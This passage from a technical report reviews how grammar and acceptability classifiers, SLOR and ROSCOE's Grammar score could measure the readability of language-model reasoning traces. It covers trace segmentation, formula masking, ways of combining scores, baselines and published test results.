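from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. They tested this on minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable. With the Qwen2 model, the better sentence got the higher score in 89.0% of English pairs, against 80.4% when they simply compared how probable the model found each sentence. A majority vote of 20 crowd workers had been right in 88.6%. All of the models and methods had trouble when the bad sentence was a reordering of the good one's words, which is a worry for anyone hoping to detect scrambled text.

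Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Explain-then-Process* that models can often explain a grammatical rule that they fail to apply. On a set of harder English sentence pairs, GPT-4o chose correctly 75.8% of the time after receiving an unrelated explanation and 90.2% after receiving a relevant one. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the figure to 95.2%. Models struggled partly because they tended to begin by paraphrasing both sentences, which hid the grammatical difference between them. This habit might do less harm when models score chain-of-thought traces, because readers can usually understand a sentence that can be paraphrased faithfully.

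Judging minimal pairs is easier than scoring a trace in one respect, because the model only has to rank two versions of a sentence. A sentence in a trace has no corrected version to compare it with, so its score has to be interpretable on its own.

### Why the probability is not a degree of acceptability

An acceptability classifier's score is best understood as its confidence in a yes-or-no label. CoLA labels each sentence only as acceptable or unacceptable, and the training error keeps shrinking as the output for the correct label approaches 1. The training therefore gives little reason to think that a sentence scored 0.99 is more natural than one scored 0.70.

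Lau and colleagues found in several experiments that people's ratings come in degrees. In one, they translated English sentences by machine into another language and back, then asked people to rate the results from 1 to 4 for naturalness. One original sentence ended "their firepower was deadly" and had an average rating of 3.69. After translation through Spanish, the ending became "their firepower was mortal" and the rating fell to 3.00. Translation through Norwegian produced "their firepower fatal", which got 2.40, and translation through Japanese produced "firepower they were fatal", which got 1.18.

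Individuals used the middle of the scale, so an average of 2.40 need not mean that some people found the sentence fine and others found it terrible. Lau and colleagues also asked people to rate numbers on a sliding scale from odd to even, and pictures of bodies on one from thin to fat. Hardly anyone chose the middle for the numbers, and the ratings for sentences looked like those for body weight. This shows that acceptability is graded, though Lau and colleagues accept that the underlying grammar could still be a matter of yes or no.

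Vázquez Martínez (2021), in *The Acceptability Delta Criterion*, tested whether CoLA classifiers reproduce these degrees of acceptability, using 2,365 minimal pairs with reliable human ratings. The two criteria were whether the classifier scored the better sentence higher and whether the gap between its scores was within half a standard deviation of the gap between the human ratings, after scores and ratings were put on the same scale.

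| Model | Right order | Right order and similar gap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on CoLA | 94% | 31% |
| BERT without CoLA training | 87% | 38% |
| Three-word frequency model | 75% | 30% |

Training BERT on CoLA made it better at choosing the more acceptable sentence but worse at estimating how much more acceptable that sentence was. On the estimation task, it barely outperformed a trigram model, which uses only the frequencies of three-word sequences.

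The comparison may be slightly unfair to the classifier. Vázquez Martínez scored each sentence by the probability of the winning label, with a minus sign if that label was "unacceptable". The winning label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so no score can fall between −0.5 and 0.5, and a small change in probability can move a borderline sentence's score across that gap. Using P(acceptable) directly would avoid the jump, but training on yes-or-no labels still doesn't necessarily teach a classifier how far apart sentences are in acceptability.

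The output is also not necessarily a reliable probability. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the sentences it scores at 0.9, about 90% really are acceptable. Vázquez Martínez notes that softmax outputs generally need a further correction to be calibrated. A common method is to divide both scores by a constant before the softmax step, choosing the constant on labelled sentences that were not used in training. With a constant of 2, the earlier output of 0.92 becomes 0.78. The correction lowers the classifier's confidence but never changes the order of sentences, so it matters only to people who use the scores for more than ranking.

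A classifier calibrated on CoLA would not stay calibrated on traces, partly because the share of bad sentences is different. Suppose a trace has 1,000 sentences, 10 of them garbled, and the invented classifier above has the same error rates as before. It would reject 6 of the garbled sentences and about 71 of the good ones, so fewer than one in twelve rejected sentences would be garbled, compared with 18 of 23 in the original test of 100 sentences.

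A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. "Maryann should leaving" and "Kim persuaded it to rain" are both labeled unacceptable in CoLA. In a trace, a wrong verb ending rarely stops a reader from following the argument, but a verb with an impossible object may be a sign of word salad.

Unacceptable sentences in CoLA tend to have one fault each, because linguists write them as near copies of acceptable ones. Word salad has many faults, so it might be easy for a classifier to reject, but results on CoLA can't show whether it is. At an earlier stage of training, Warstadt and colleagues trained their networks to tell real sentences from fakes. They made some of the fakes by shuffling words, such as "what happened in to the empire early the traditional roman portrait?" A team mainly worried about word salad could add examples like this to its training data.

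### SLOR, a score that needs no labels

A language model can also score sentences without any acceptability labels, because it assigns a probability to every sentence and people produce acceptable sentences more often than unacceptable ones. But the raw probability is misleading because it is also lower for longer sentences and for sentences with rare words. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Lau and colleagues point out that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because people seldom mention yaks.

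The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for both:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − sum of the words' unigram log probabilities) ÷ number of words

A word's unigram probability is its share of all the words in a large corpus, regardless of context. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Log probability | Sum of unigram log probabilities | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw a cat" | −18 | −26 | 2.0 |
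| "I saw a yak" | −23 | −31 | 2.0 |
| "saw yak a I" | −33 | −31 | −0.5 |

For the second sentence, SLOR is (−23 + 31) ÷ 4 = 2.0. The word "yak" lowers the totals in both columns by five points, so its effect cancels out. SLOR can be understood as how much more likely context makes each word, on average, than it would be by itself. Context makes the words much more likely in a good sentence, but only slightly more likely, or even less likely, in a scrambled one.

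Lau and colleagues compared such scores with people's average ratings. On sentences from the British National Corpus, their best language model's raw log probabilities correlated with the ratings at 0.32, and its SLOR scores at 0.53. One person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at about 0.7. The models were small by current standards and were trained on about 100 million words.

SLOR has no fixed range, so a yes-or-no answer requires choosing a threshold. The score also depends on which language model supplies the probabilities. Using the model that wrote the trace would be a mistake, because it may assign high probability to text that people find strange. A model trained on human writing is a better choice, but the unigram probabilities should then come from the same training text. Ide and colleagues left SLOR out of their comparison because the developers of their models had not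 published the training text. Word counts from another large corpus would be a workable approximation.

### A fluency classifier from style transfer

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) first used their classifier to replace perplexity, a cruder probability score, as a measure of fluency. Their paper, *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, is about style transfer, in which a program rewrites a sentence in another style, such as Shakespeare's, without changing its meaning. They needed to check that the rewritten sentences were fluent. Of 23 earlier papers they surveyed, only ten had measured fluency, and nine of those used perplexity.

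Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, averaged over its words. The averaging corrects for length, but unlike SLOR, perplexity doesn't correct for word frequency. Krishna and colleagues objected that perplexity has no upper limit and that unnatural sentences made of common words tend to get good scores. They replaced it with RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on CoLA.

The classifier's output counted as a pass or a fail for each sentence. A rewritten sentence that failed got an overall score of zero, however well it matched the target style or kept the original meaning. The system's fluency score was the share of its sentences that passed.

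Krishna and colleagues checked the classifier by running it on reference sentences written by people. It passed 89.7% of those in a collection of formal and informal modern English, and a smaller share of those based on Shakespeare's plays, which they took as confirmation that it works. These results are not enough evidence on their own, since a classifier that passed everything would score 100%. This one didn't pass everything, as it passed only 52.5% and 53.7% of the sentences from two older style-transfer systems on the modern collection. But it also passed 90.4% of the output of Krishna and colleagues' own system, slightly more than it passed of the human sentences, so a high score doesn't mean that a text is as well written as human prose.

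The classifier has probably spread partly because it is easy to obtain. The project's code repository, *style transfer paraphrase*, credits David Dale with making it available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and reports that it correlated better with human judgements than other CoLA models there. The model card, cointegrated's *roberta-large-cola-krishna2020*, says the classifier is meant to judge the fluency of machine-generated English sentences. Researchers later applied it to individual steps of written reasoning, although neither CoLA nor the style-transfer tests had included any such steps.

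## Preparing a reasoning trace and computing its score

A raw trace mixes sentences with formulas, code, lists and text copied from the question. Detectors and classifiers are designed for ordinary sentences, so a team has to clean up the trace and cut it into segments, usually sentences or lines, before scoring each one. The team then combines the segment scores into one number for the trace and compares that number with a baseline. Formulas are best handled first, because they cause errors in the programs that split sentences and identify languages.

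### Formulas, code and copied text

*POS Tagging and its Applications for Mathematics* (2014) points out that the usual part-of-speech labels don't include one for formulas. A checker that relies on these labels, such as LanguageTool, has to treat a formula as some ordinary kind of word. A team can avoid this by dropping formulas, replacing them with a placeholder or writing them out in words.

The simplest option is to drop sentences that contain material such as formulas. *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement* (2019) did this for one sample of edited scientific prose, leaving out every sentence that contained a placeholder, such as one for a formula. In a mathematical trace, this could remove most of the reasoning. It would also hide any shift toward writing in symbols that training caused.

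Replacing a formula with a placeholder keeps the words around it. The best evidence on how detectors handle placeholders comes from a 2016 competition described in *A Report on the Automatic Evaluation of Scientific Writing Shared Task* (Daudaravicius, Banchs and colleagues, 2016). The organisers took about 1.2 million training sentences, mainly from physics and mathematics papers, and replaced the formulas with a token. The competing programs had to predict which sentences a professional editor had changed. The best program had an F1 score of 0.63, against 0.45 for random guessing. A program based on LanguageTool and another grammar checker had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.37.

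Newer detectors would probably do better, but the editors' inconsistency limits how high any detector can score. Flickinger, Goodman and Packard (2016), in *UW-Stanford System Description for AESW 2016 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Detection*, counted 710 places where editors had added a hyphen to "second order" and 636 where they had not.

Flickinger and colleagues also found that placeholders lose grammatical information. The same token can stand for a noun, as in "the root is [formula]", or for a whole clause, as in "since [formula], the root is positive". A detector that treats every placeholder as a noun may report a missing verb in the second example. They suggest attaching the original formula to the token so a program can look it up.

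The choice of placeholder also matters. *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (2020) added the competition's special tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to use them. An off-the-shelf classifier has not been trained on such tokens, and a spelling checker may mark an invented token as an error. A name such as "Alpha" is probably safer because it is a real word and needs no article.

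Writing formulas out in words solves the missing-verb problem, because "x² = 9" becomes "x squared equals nine". However, long formulas become very long sentences, unlike the short examples in CoLA. The conversion program can also make mistakes. *MathBridge* (2024) pairs spoken formulas with their code in LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use. The dataset is meant for turning speech into LaTeX, but a team could train a converter on the same pairs in reverse.

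Code blocks are best dropped, since the rules of English don't apply to them. List items are often fragments, so they are best joined to the sentence that introduces them, or the punctuation rules should at least be switched off for them. Text copied from the question should also be removed, because the model didn't compose it and a few clean copied sentences could raise the score of a bad trace. The team should record how much text it removes, because garbled writing inside a code block would otherwise go unnoticed.

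### Splitting the trace into segments

*TRACES* (2026) lists several ways to divide a trace, from single sentences to steps chosen by a language model, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on what a reasoning step is. The sentence is the natural unit for scoring grammar, because detectors and classifiers were trained on sentences.

Ordinary sentence splitters can work well on mathematics after some preparation. Horowitz and Hathaway (2024), in *Fine-Tuning BERTs for Definition Extraction from Mathematical Text*, used spaCy, a language-processing toolkit, to split definitions and abstracts written in LaTeX. At first, it ran some sentences together and broke others in the wrong place. They moved punctuation outside the formulas, replaced exclamation marks with a nonsense word and made spaCy treat each formula as a single token. It then made no more than 30 errors in thousands of sentences.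 However, their texts were tidy, and they had marked by hand some formulas that lacked LaTeX delimiters. Results on traces will probably be worse, since many lines have no full stop and formulas may be unmarked.

Most researchers who study reasoning steps split traces at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026). This can cut a derivation or code in half. *StepWiser* (2025) reports that it also separates explanations from their equations. That is a serious problem for a grammar score, because "so we get" becomes a fragment. Wang, Singh and colleagues split at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This keeps derivations together, but word salad without punctuation could end up in one huge segment with the good sentences around it.

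Another method splits the trace at words that often begin a new step, such as "Wait", "So" and "Therefore". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this on 545 traces from a small DeepSeek model answering science questions. Of the resulting segments, 91.5% matched a division made by GPT-5 Mini, and nearly all the rest should have been split further. The study also tried grouping sentences with similar meanings, but the boundaries were too unstable to use.

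Keyword splitting seems less suitable for scoring grammar than for studying steps. The program merged any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next one, which would hide many of the fragments that a grammar scorer is meant to find. Keyword splitting also depends on the words that the model uses to begin a step. If training changes those words, the program will stop splitting there, and the score may change for that reason alone.

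A language model can find boundaries that simple rules miss, but Wang, Singh and colleagues warn that its divisions vary between runs and that it may alter the text. If it corrects an ungrammatical sentence while copying it, the error is lost before scoring. The instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) require the pieces to reproduce the original exactly when joined, which a program can easily check. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), a program cuts the trace at punctuation and line breaks, and the model only decides which cuts are real boundaries, so it cannot alter the text.

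This last method looks like the best one if a team has enough compute to run a model on every trace. Otherwise, the team can use less compute by running a sentence splitter on text with masked formulas, then joining any line that ends without punctuation to the next one. With either method, the team should read a few dozen split traces before trusting the scores.

### Separating languages

A classifier trained on English will probably reject an acceptable Chinese sentence, so each segment needs a language label before scoring. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) ran a language identifier on each line and labelled the line "unknown" if the identifier's confidence was below 0.5. The unknown lines usually mixed languages or were mostly symbols.

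*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) removes formulas, digits, single letters and function names such as "sin", then looks for switches between Chinese characters and the Latin alphabet. Looking for a change of script wouldn't work for English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, so *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study, never relies on script alone for such pairs.

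The team can then score the English segments and separately report the share of text in other languages. They could score the Chinese segments with another classifier, but a 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as a 0.8 from the other. The "unknown" segments need to stay in the analysis because they may include some of the worst word salad.

### Scoring a segment alone or with its context

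*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of automatic scores for written reasoning, applies Krishna and colleagues' classifier to each step separately. This matches the classifier's training, because CoLA's sentences also come without context. But it penalizes fragments. For example, "So 3 or 7." is natural after a step that finds two roots, but much odder in isolation.

Some errors also can't be detected without context. Daudaravicius and colleagues describe an editor who changed "Next, we give the stability analysis" to "a stability analysis". None of the competing programs flagged the sentence, and nothing in it shows which article is right.

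Adding context can make scores misleading. ROSCOE includes two scores based on perplexity, one that uses all the previous steps as context and one that uses only the current step. If a trace keeps repeating itself, each repetition is easier to predict from the previous ones, so the score with context may improve as the trace gets worse. A classifier that takes two segments at once may miss a bad sentence when it is paired with a good one.

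A reasonable compromise is to score every segment alone, then rescore only those with low scores together with the previous segment. Fragments that make sense in context should then score higher, while most word salad should still score badly.

### Combining segment scores

ROSCOE's grammar score is the mean of the step scores, which is easy to understand but can hide a short bad passage. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose three traces have 200 segments each.

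| Trace | Mean | Minimum | Share below 0.5 | Lowest average of 10 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 segments at 0.90, then 5 of word salad at 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 2.5% | 0.50 |
| 199 segments at 0.90 and one harmless fragment at 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.82 |
| All 200 segments at 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0% | 0.88 |

The mean gives the first and third traces the same score, although only the first contains word salad. The minimum separates those two but can't distinguish a trace with five segments of word salad from one with a single harmless fragment.

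Golovneva and colleagues use the worst case for some of their other scores, such as those for contradictions, because one contradiction can ruin an argument. One low grammar score is much weaker evidence of a problem. The minimum also tends to fall as traces get longer. If each good segment has an independent 1% chance of a very low score, about 10% of sound 10-segment traces will contain at least one such score, compared with 87% of 200-segment traces. Since traces often lengthen during training, the minimum could fall even if the quality of the writing stayed the same.

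The share of a trace that scores below a cut-off depends much less on length. *CLORE* (2026) reports a similar measure, asking three language models what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant and averaging their answers. A share doesn't show whether the bad segments are together or scattered, or how far below the cut-off they fall. A cut-off chosen for one dataset may not suit another. Counting words is better than counting segments, because a two-word line then doesn't weigh as much as a long sentence.

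A running average of the scores along the trace shows where the writing gets worse. In the first trace, it falls to 0.50 around the word salad, while a lone fragment lowers it only to 0.82. A bad passage much shorter than the averaging window will barely lower the average. A single window length is hard to justify for every purpose, so a team could try two, perhaps 5 and 20 segments.

The share below a cut-off and the lowest running average work well together because the first measures how much bad writing there is and the second measures how concentrated it is. The mean is still useful for comparing large numbers of traces, but a good mean doesn't show that an individual trace is free of bad writing.

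### Choosing a baseline

A mean of 0.70 is hard to interpret by itself, because formulas and shorthand lower the scores of good traces. The team needs to compare it with the score of similar text prepared in the same way.

The same model's final answers are easy to collect for comparison and cover the same problems, but a gap between the scores of traces and answers is normal and doesn't show that training has damaged the traces. A model usually writes its answer for a reader and its trace for nobody in particular. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that asking models to explain their reasoning to a listener changed how they spread information across the trace and lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 67% to 63%. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that final answers mostly stay in the language of the question even when the traces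 mix languages.

Traces from an earlier checkpoint are a better baseline for finding out what training changed. Both checkpoints should get the same problems, since harder ones tend to produce more language mixing and perhaps other changes in style. The earlier checkpoint also has to be late enough in training to produce usable traces. Sullivan and Koller's untrained models gave an answer and then invented further questions, which a team would have to cut off. When Sullivan and Koller compared two training methods, they also matched checkpoints by accuracy, so that a difference in skill would not be mistaken for a difference in language. The earlier traces may already be hard to read, in which case a steady score doesn't show that the later ones are readable.

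Worked solutions written by people provide a standard of comparison from outside the model. But published solutions are much tidier than reasoning in progress because they leave out false starts. People's rough working would be a fairer comparison but is harder to collect. Published prose also contains errors. Editors changed about 36% of the test sentences in the 2016 competition, though that figure is probably higher than normal because the organisers used only paragraphs with at least one edit.

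The earlier checkpoint is the best main baseline for monitoring a training run. Comparing both checkpoints' traces with a small set of human solutions can then show whether both are far from ordinary mathematical writing.

### A worked example

The following invented trace finds two numbers that add to 10 and multiply to 21. A line gets one error if it starts without a capital letter, one if it ends without a full stop, and one if it has no verb written as a word. "Factor" and "Check" count as verbs. The classifier probabilities are also invented.

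| Line | Text | Errors | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need two numbers that add to 10 and multiply to 21. | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Let x be one number, so the other is 10 − x. | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | The product is 21, so we get | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | x(10 − x) = 21. | 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | so x² − 10x + 21 = 0. | 2 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Factor: (x − 3)(x − 7) = 0. | 0 | 0.60 |
| 7 | So 3 or 7. | 1 | 0.45 |
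| 8 | Check: 3 + 7 = 10, 3 × 7 = 21, ok. | 0 | 0.40 |

The reasoning is correct and easy to follow. Suppose the team joins lines 3 and 4, which form one sentence, and replaces every formula that contains an operator with "Alpha".

| Segment | Text | Errors | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need two numbers that add to 10 and multiply to 21. | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Let x be one number, so the other is Alpha. | 0 | 0.90 |
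| 3 | The product is 21, so we get Alpha. | 0 | 0.92 |
| 4 | so Alpha. | 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Factor: Alpha. | 0 | 0.65 |
| 6 | So 3 or 7. | 1 | 0.45 |
| 7 | Check: Alpha, Alpha, ok. | 0 | 0.55 |

Anything between two spaces, including a plus sign, counts as a word in the totals below. Average correctness uses Wisniewski and colleagues' formula, with segments in place of sentences.

| Measure | Original lines | Merged and masked |
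|---|---|---|
| Errors | 6 | 3 |
| Errors per 100 words | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Share of segments with an error | 50% | 29% |
| Average correctness | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Mean probability | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Minimum probability | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share of segments below 0.5 | 63% | 29% |
| Lowest average of three in a row | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Every measure improves, although the reasoning is the same. The number of errors halves, but the rate per 100 words falls much less because masking shortens the trace from 68 words to 42. Merging alone would have cut the rate to 4.4, but masking raises it to 7.1 without adding an error.

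Other choices would give different results. Dropping every line that contains a formula leaves lines 1, 3 and 7 of the original, two of which have an error. Writing the formulas out in words after merging leaves two errors in total, because "equals" supplies the missing verb in "so x² − 10x + 21 = 0".

Differences of this size could easily mislead a team comparing checkpoints. If the later checkpoint starts putting its equations on separate lines, a line-by-line score may fall even though its grammar is no worse. One way to check is to score both checkpoints with two segmentation methods and see whether the score falls under both.

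## What a published test on reasoning steps found

The main published evidence on grammar scores for reasoning comes from ROSCOE, a set of 18 automatic scores that Golovneva and colleagues released in December 2022. Its Grammar score is the mean probability that Krishna and colleagues' acceptability classifier, used without further training, gives to the steps.

The test predates DeepSeek-R1 by two years. Some of the reasoning came from reference solutions, mostly written by people, and the rest came from GPT-3-era models, which usually wrote a few short sentences. The test can show what an acceptability classifier reacts to in written reasoning, but not how well it would work on thousands of words of reasoning from R1-Zero.

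### Damaging solutions on purpose

Golovneva and colleagues took six datasets with step-by-step solutions and damaged half of the solutions in known ways. They added grammar errors by changing a verb's tense, dropping a verb or swapping words at random. Other kinds of damage harmed the reasoning but mostly left the sentences well formed. These included repeating, removing or negating a step, reordering the steps, and inserting a step from an unrelated problem. The researchers also replaced named entities in some solutions, and changed or shuffled numbers and operations in the mathematical ones.

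A useful score should usually be higher for undamaged solutions than for damaged ones. To measure this, Golovneva and colleagues used Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. With two groups of solutions, it works out as

D = (pairs where the undamaged solution scores higher − pairs where the damaged one does) ÷ all pairs

where each pair has one solution from each group. Suppose three undamaged solutions score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three damaged ones score 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. There are nine pairs. The undamaged solution scores higher in eight of them, and the only exception is 0.70 against 0.85. D is therefore (8 − 1) ÷ 9, or about 0.78. A score that ignored the damage would have a D near 0, and one that tended to prefer damaged solutions would have a negative D.

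A positive D means that better solutions score higher. The paper's formula, taken literally, implies the opposite: its variable marks the presence of an error, so a score that falls when there is an error would get a negative D. However, the paper explains a D of 1 as meaning that every solution above some threshold is free of the error and every solution below it has the error. The published averages agree with this explanation. On the MATH dataset, the mean Grammar score was 0.909 for undamaged solutions and 0.854 for those with grammar errors, and the reported D is positive.

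### What the Grammar score detected

The table gives the Grammar score's results for three kinds of damage. The last column converts the D for grammar errors into the share of pairs in which the undamaged solution scored higher, assuming no ties. A dash means the paper gives no result for that combination.

| Dataset | Grammar error | Replaced entity | Shuffled steps | Pairs ranked correctly for grammar errors |
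|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC (commonsense facts) | 0.859 | 0.722 | – | 93% |
| ProofWriter (invented facts and rules) | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.007 | 89% |
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 0.604 | 0.365 | 0.044 | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.392 | – | 0.012 | 70% |
| AQUA (algebra word problems) | 0.359 | – | −0.043 | 68% |

The classifier clearly detects broken grammar in reasoning steps, though it was never trained on such steps. But it does much worse on the two mathematical datasets, which most resemble the traces this kind of monitoring would often have to handle.

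Two examples from MATH show how uneven the scores can be. "One raise to any power be one, so our answer be 1" scored 0.053, the lowest in its group, although its meaning is obvious. Another solution was missing the verb "find" and began "To the expected value of a double roll", yet it scored 0.982, well above the average for undamaged solutions.

Part of the difference between datasets probably comes from averaging. If an undamaged step scores 0.95 and a damaged one 0.15, one damaged step lowers the mean to 0.55 in a two-step solution, but only to 0.87 in a ten-step one. EQASC solutions typically have about two steps, and many mathematical solutions have more. Formulas may also have lowered the scores of undamaged mathematical solutions and made them less consistent. The paper does not separate these explanations.

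The results for shuffled steps are close to zero on all four datasets where the paper reports them. One would expect this from a program that scores each step alone and averages the scores, because reordering the steps doesn't change the average. Repeating a step also made little difference, with every D within about 0.11 of zero. Wrong numbers or operations had little effect on the score in MATH, where no D was above 0.06.

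ASDIV, the sixth dataset, has only one-line equations as solutions, so Golovneva and colleagues added no grammar errors to it. Grammar had a D of 0.470 for shuffled operations there, but −0.007 for shuffled numbers. These results are hard to interpret because a bare equation looks nothing like the sentences the classifier learned from.

### Odd meanings also lowered the score

Replacing entities lowered the Grammar score on all three datasets where Golovneva and colleagues tried it. On EQASC, the effect was nearly as large as that of grammar errors. They explain that the classifier also penalises text that sounds unnatural. In their example, a solution about ants that includes the sentence "Most pupal steps go through larval stages after hatching" scored 0.258, the lowest in its group.

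This sensitivity could be useful because word salad often combines words that don't belong together, and a score based only on syntax might miss some of it. But a correct solution to an unusual problem can also sound odd. The problems in ProofWriter, for example, involve cows that eat cows.

The experiment also doesn't show cleanly how much of the effect comes from meaning, because replacing a noun can break the grammar around it, as when a singular noun replaces a plural one. For example, the next sentence of the ant solution begins "Brood are", which some readers would consider ungrammatical.

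Some of the undamaged solutions also had errors. One reference solution in EQASC contains "Eagles are a big bird" and scored 0.529. The low score was arguably correct, but the solution still counted as undamaged in the test. Such errors probably make the reported correlations a little lower than they would be if the undamaged solutions had no errors.

### How Grammar compared with the other scores

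ROSCOE's two perplexity scores, which use an early language model, GPT-2 Large, were worse than its Grammar score at detecting grammar errors on every dataset. The version that used all the previous steps as context had a D between 0.112 and 0.379.

That version also tended to give higher scores to solutions with a repeated step. Its D for repetition was negative on all five datasets with more than one step and reached −0.690 on EQASC.

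Another ROSCOE score, Info-Chain, did better than Grammar at detecting grammar errors on EntailmentBank, MATH and AQUA. It turns the problem and the whole solution into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the two lists are. With off-the-shelf models, Info-Chain could hardly detect grammar errors, with D below 0.1 on every dataset. After Golovneva and colleagues trained the underlying model on other solutions with the same kinds of damage, D rose to 0.752 on EntailmentBank and 0.694 on MATH.

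The comparison is therefore not quite fair, because Grammar had no such training. But it suggests that a team with examples of its own bad traces could gain a lot by training a scorer on them, though the scorer might learn to recognise those particular faults and miss others.

The paper's main results table can make the language scores look better than they are. It groups Grammar and perplexity as "language coherence" and reports the group's highest correlation for any kind of damage. The group's 0.859 on EQASC, for instance, is Grammar's result for injected grammar errors, so it doesn't show whether the language scores can detect a missing or misplaced step.

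Golovneva and colleagues also made up to three random changes to each solution to test whether more damage lowers the scores further. On MATH, the amount of damage barely affected the language scores. They suggest that some of the changes, such as a different operation or numbers in a different order, are hard to detect with scores based on language models.

### What expert judges thought of GPT-3's reasoning

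Artificial damage may not resemble the mistakes that models make, so Golovneva and colleagues also collected human judgements of reasoning written by models. They prompted GPT-3 to explain its answers on four datasets, and used existing solutions from a 175-billion-parameter model for the fifth, a set of grade-school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Five expert judges rated each trace from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence, and marked the errors in each step.

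| Dataset | Traces | Traces with a grammar error | D between Grammar and overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 210 | 8 | 0.220 |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 195 | 8 | 0.093 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 151 | 5 | 0.063 |
| SemEval (everyday stories) | 209 | 6 | −0.076 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 200 | 4 | −0.134 |

Here a positive D means that traces with higher ratings tended to have higher Grammar scores. Only the results for DROP and GSM8K are statistically significant, and they have opposite signs. Even the DROP result is weak, since when two traces differ in quality, the better one has the higher Grammar score about 61% of the time.

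On GSM8K, the only mathematical dataset of the five, Grammar also correlated negatively with coherence (−0.159) and with the absence of logical errors (−0.264). When one trace has a logical error and another does not, the one with the error has the higher Grammar score about 63% of the time. Traces with missing steps also tended to score higher than traces without them.

The paper doesn't explain this pattern. One possibility is that good solutions to these problems contain more arithmetic, which the classifier rates as unnatural. The GSM8K traces also contain calculator annotations, so a typical step includes text like "2*40 = «2*40=80»80 potted plants". A solution that skipped a calculation would have less of this text and could look more like ordinary English. The perplexity scores fit this explanation because their correlations with quality on GSM8K were even more negative, at about −0.3.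 If the explanation is right, masking the formulas might remove much of the effect, but checking this would require a new test.

Some of these results may also be due to chance. The paper reports about 50 correlations between Grammar and human judgements across the five datasets. At the usual 5% level, two or three would look significant even if Grammar had no relation to the judgements, so an isolated result such as the one for DROP is weak evidence. The GSM8K results are harder to dismiss because several are significant and in the same direction, though they are not independent because they all come from the same 200 traces.

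Grammar's correlation with the judges' assessments of grammar is positive on GSM8K (0.298), CosmosQA (0.386), e-SNLI (0.411) and SemEval (0.517), but only the SemEval correlation is significant. There are too few errors to learn much from these results. GSM8K has four faulty traces, so each accounts for a quarter of the pairs, and moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change D by 0.5.

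The judges found grammar errors in 31 of 965 traces (about 3%) and a missing step in 396 (41%). GPT-3 almost always wrote grammatical English, so even an accurate grammar score would have detected few of the problems in these traces. Traces from reinforcement learning may contain many more language errors, in which case a grammar score could be more useful than these results suggest.

The grammar question that the judges answered was also broad, covering "faulty, unconventional, or controversial grammar usage" and language that sounded unnatural. The paper's example of a grammar error is a solution that says a man "eats 4 pieces of gum a day and lasts 30 days". The wording is strange, but a reader can easily see why the next step multiplies 4 by 30.

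### Why one cut-off did not work everywhere

Somers' D depends only on the order of the scores, so a high D doesn't mean the same cut-off will work on different kinds of text. Suppose undamaged solutions in one dataset score between 0.90 and 0.95 and damaged ones between 0.80 and 0.85. In another dataset, undamaged solutions score between 0.70 and 0.75 and damaged ones between 0.60 and 0.65. D is 1 in both, but a cut-off of 0.87, which correctly separates the two groups in the first dataset, would reject every solution in the second.

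Golovneva and colleagues found this problem in practice. Their main example is the use of Info-Chain to detect repeated steps. A cut-off of about 0.95 suited EntailmentBank, but on EQASC it would have marked almost every solution as damaged, including the undamaged ones. They report that the problem generally held across their scores and kinds of damage, and also affected older scores from other researchers. Both the average and the spread of the scores changed from one dataset to another.

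A cut-off for Grammar can work poorly even within one dataset. To catch the MATH solution with the missing verb, which scored 0.982, a team would need a cut-off so high that it would also reject most undamaged solutions. A cut-off of 0.5 would avoid that but miss many damaged solutions, since damaged solutions scored 0.854 on average.

If a model being monitored during training moves on to harder problems or starts writing more formulas, its readable traces could score below a cut-off that worked well before. A cut-off chosen on human solutions or another model's traces would be even less reliable.

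### Later tests on newer models

As of December 2026, no published test appears to apply a grammar or acceptability score, by itself, to traces from models trained with reinforcement learning and check the result against readers' judgments. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) came closest in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*. They had five newer models write reasoning about 8,600 factual claims, many of them political, then damaged the traces to different degrees and tested how well various scores matched the amount of damage. Three of the models were small ones that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and another was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

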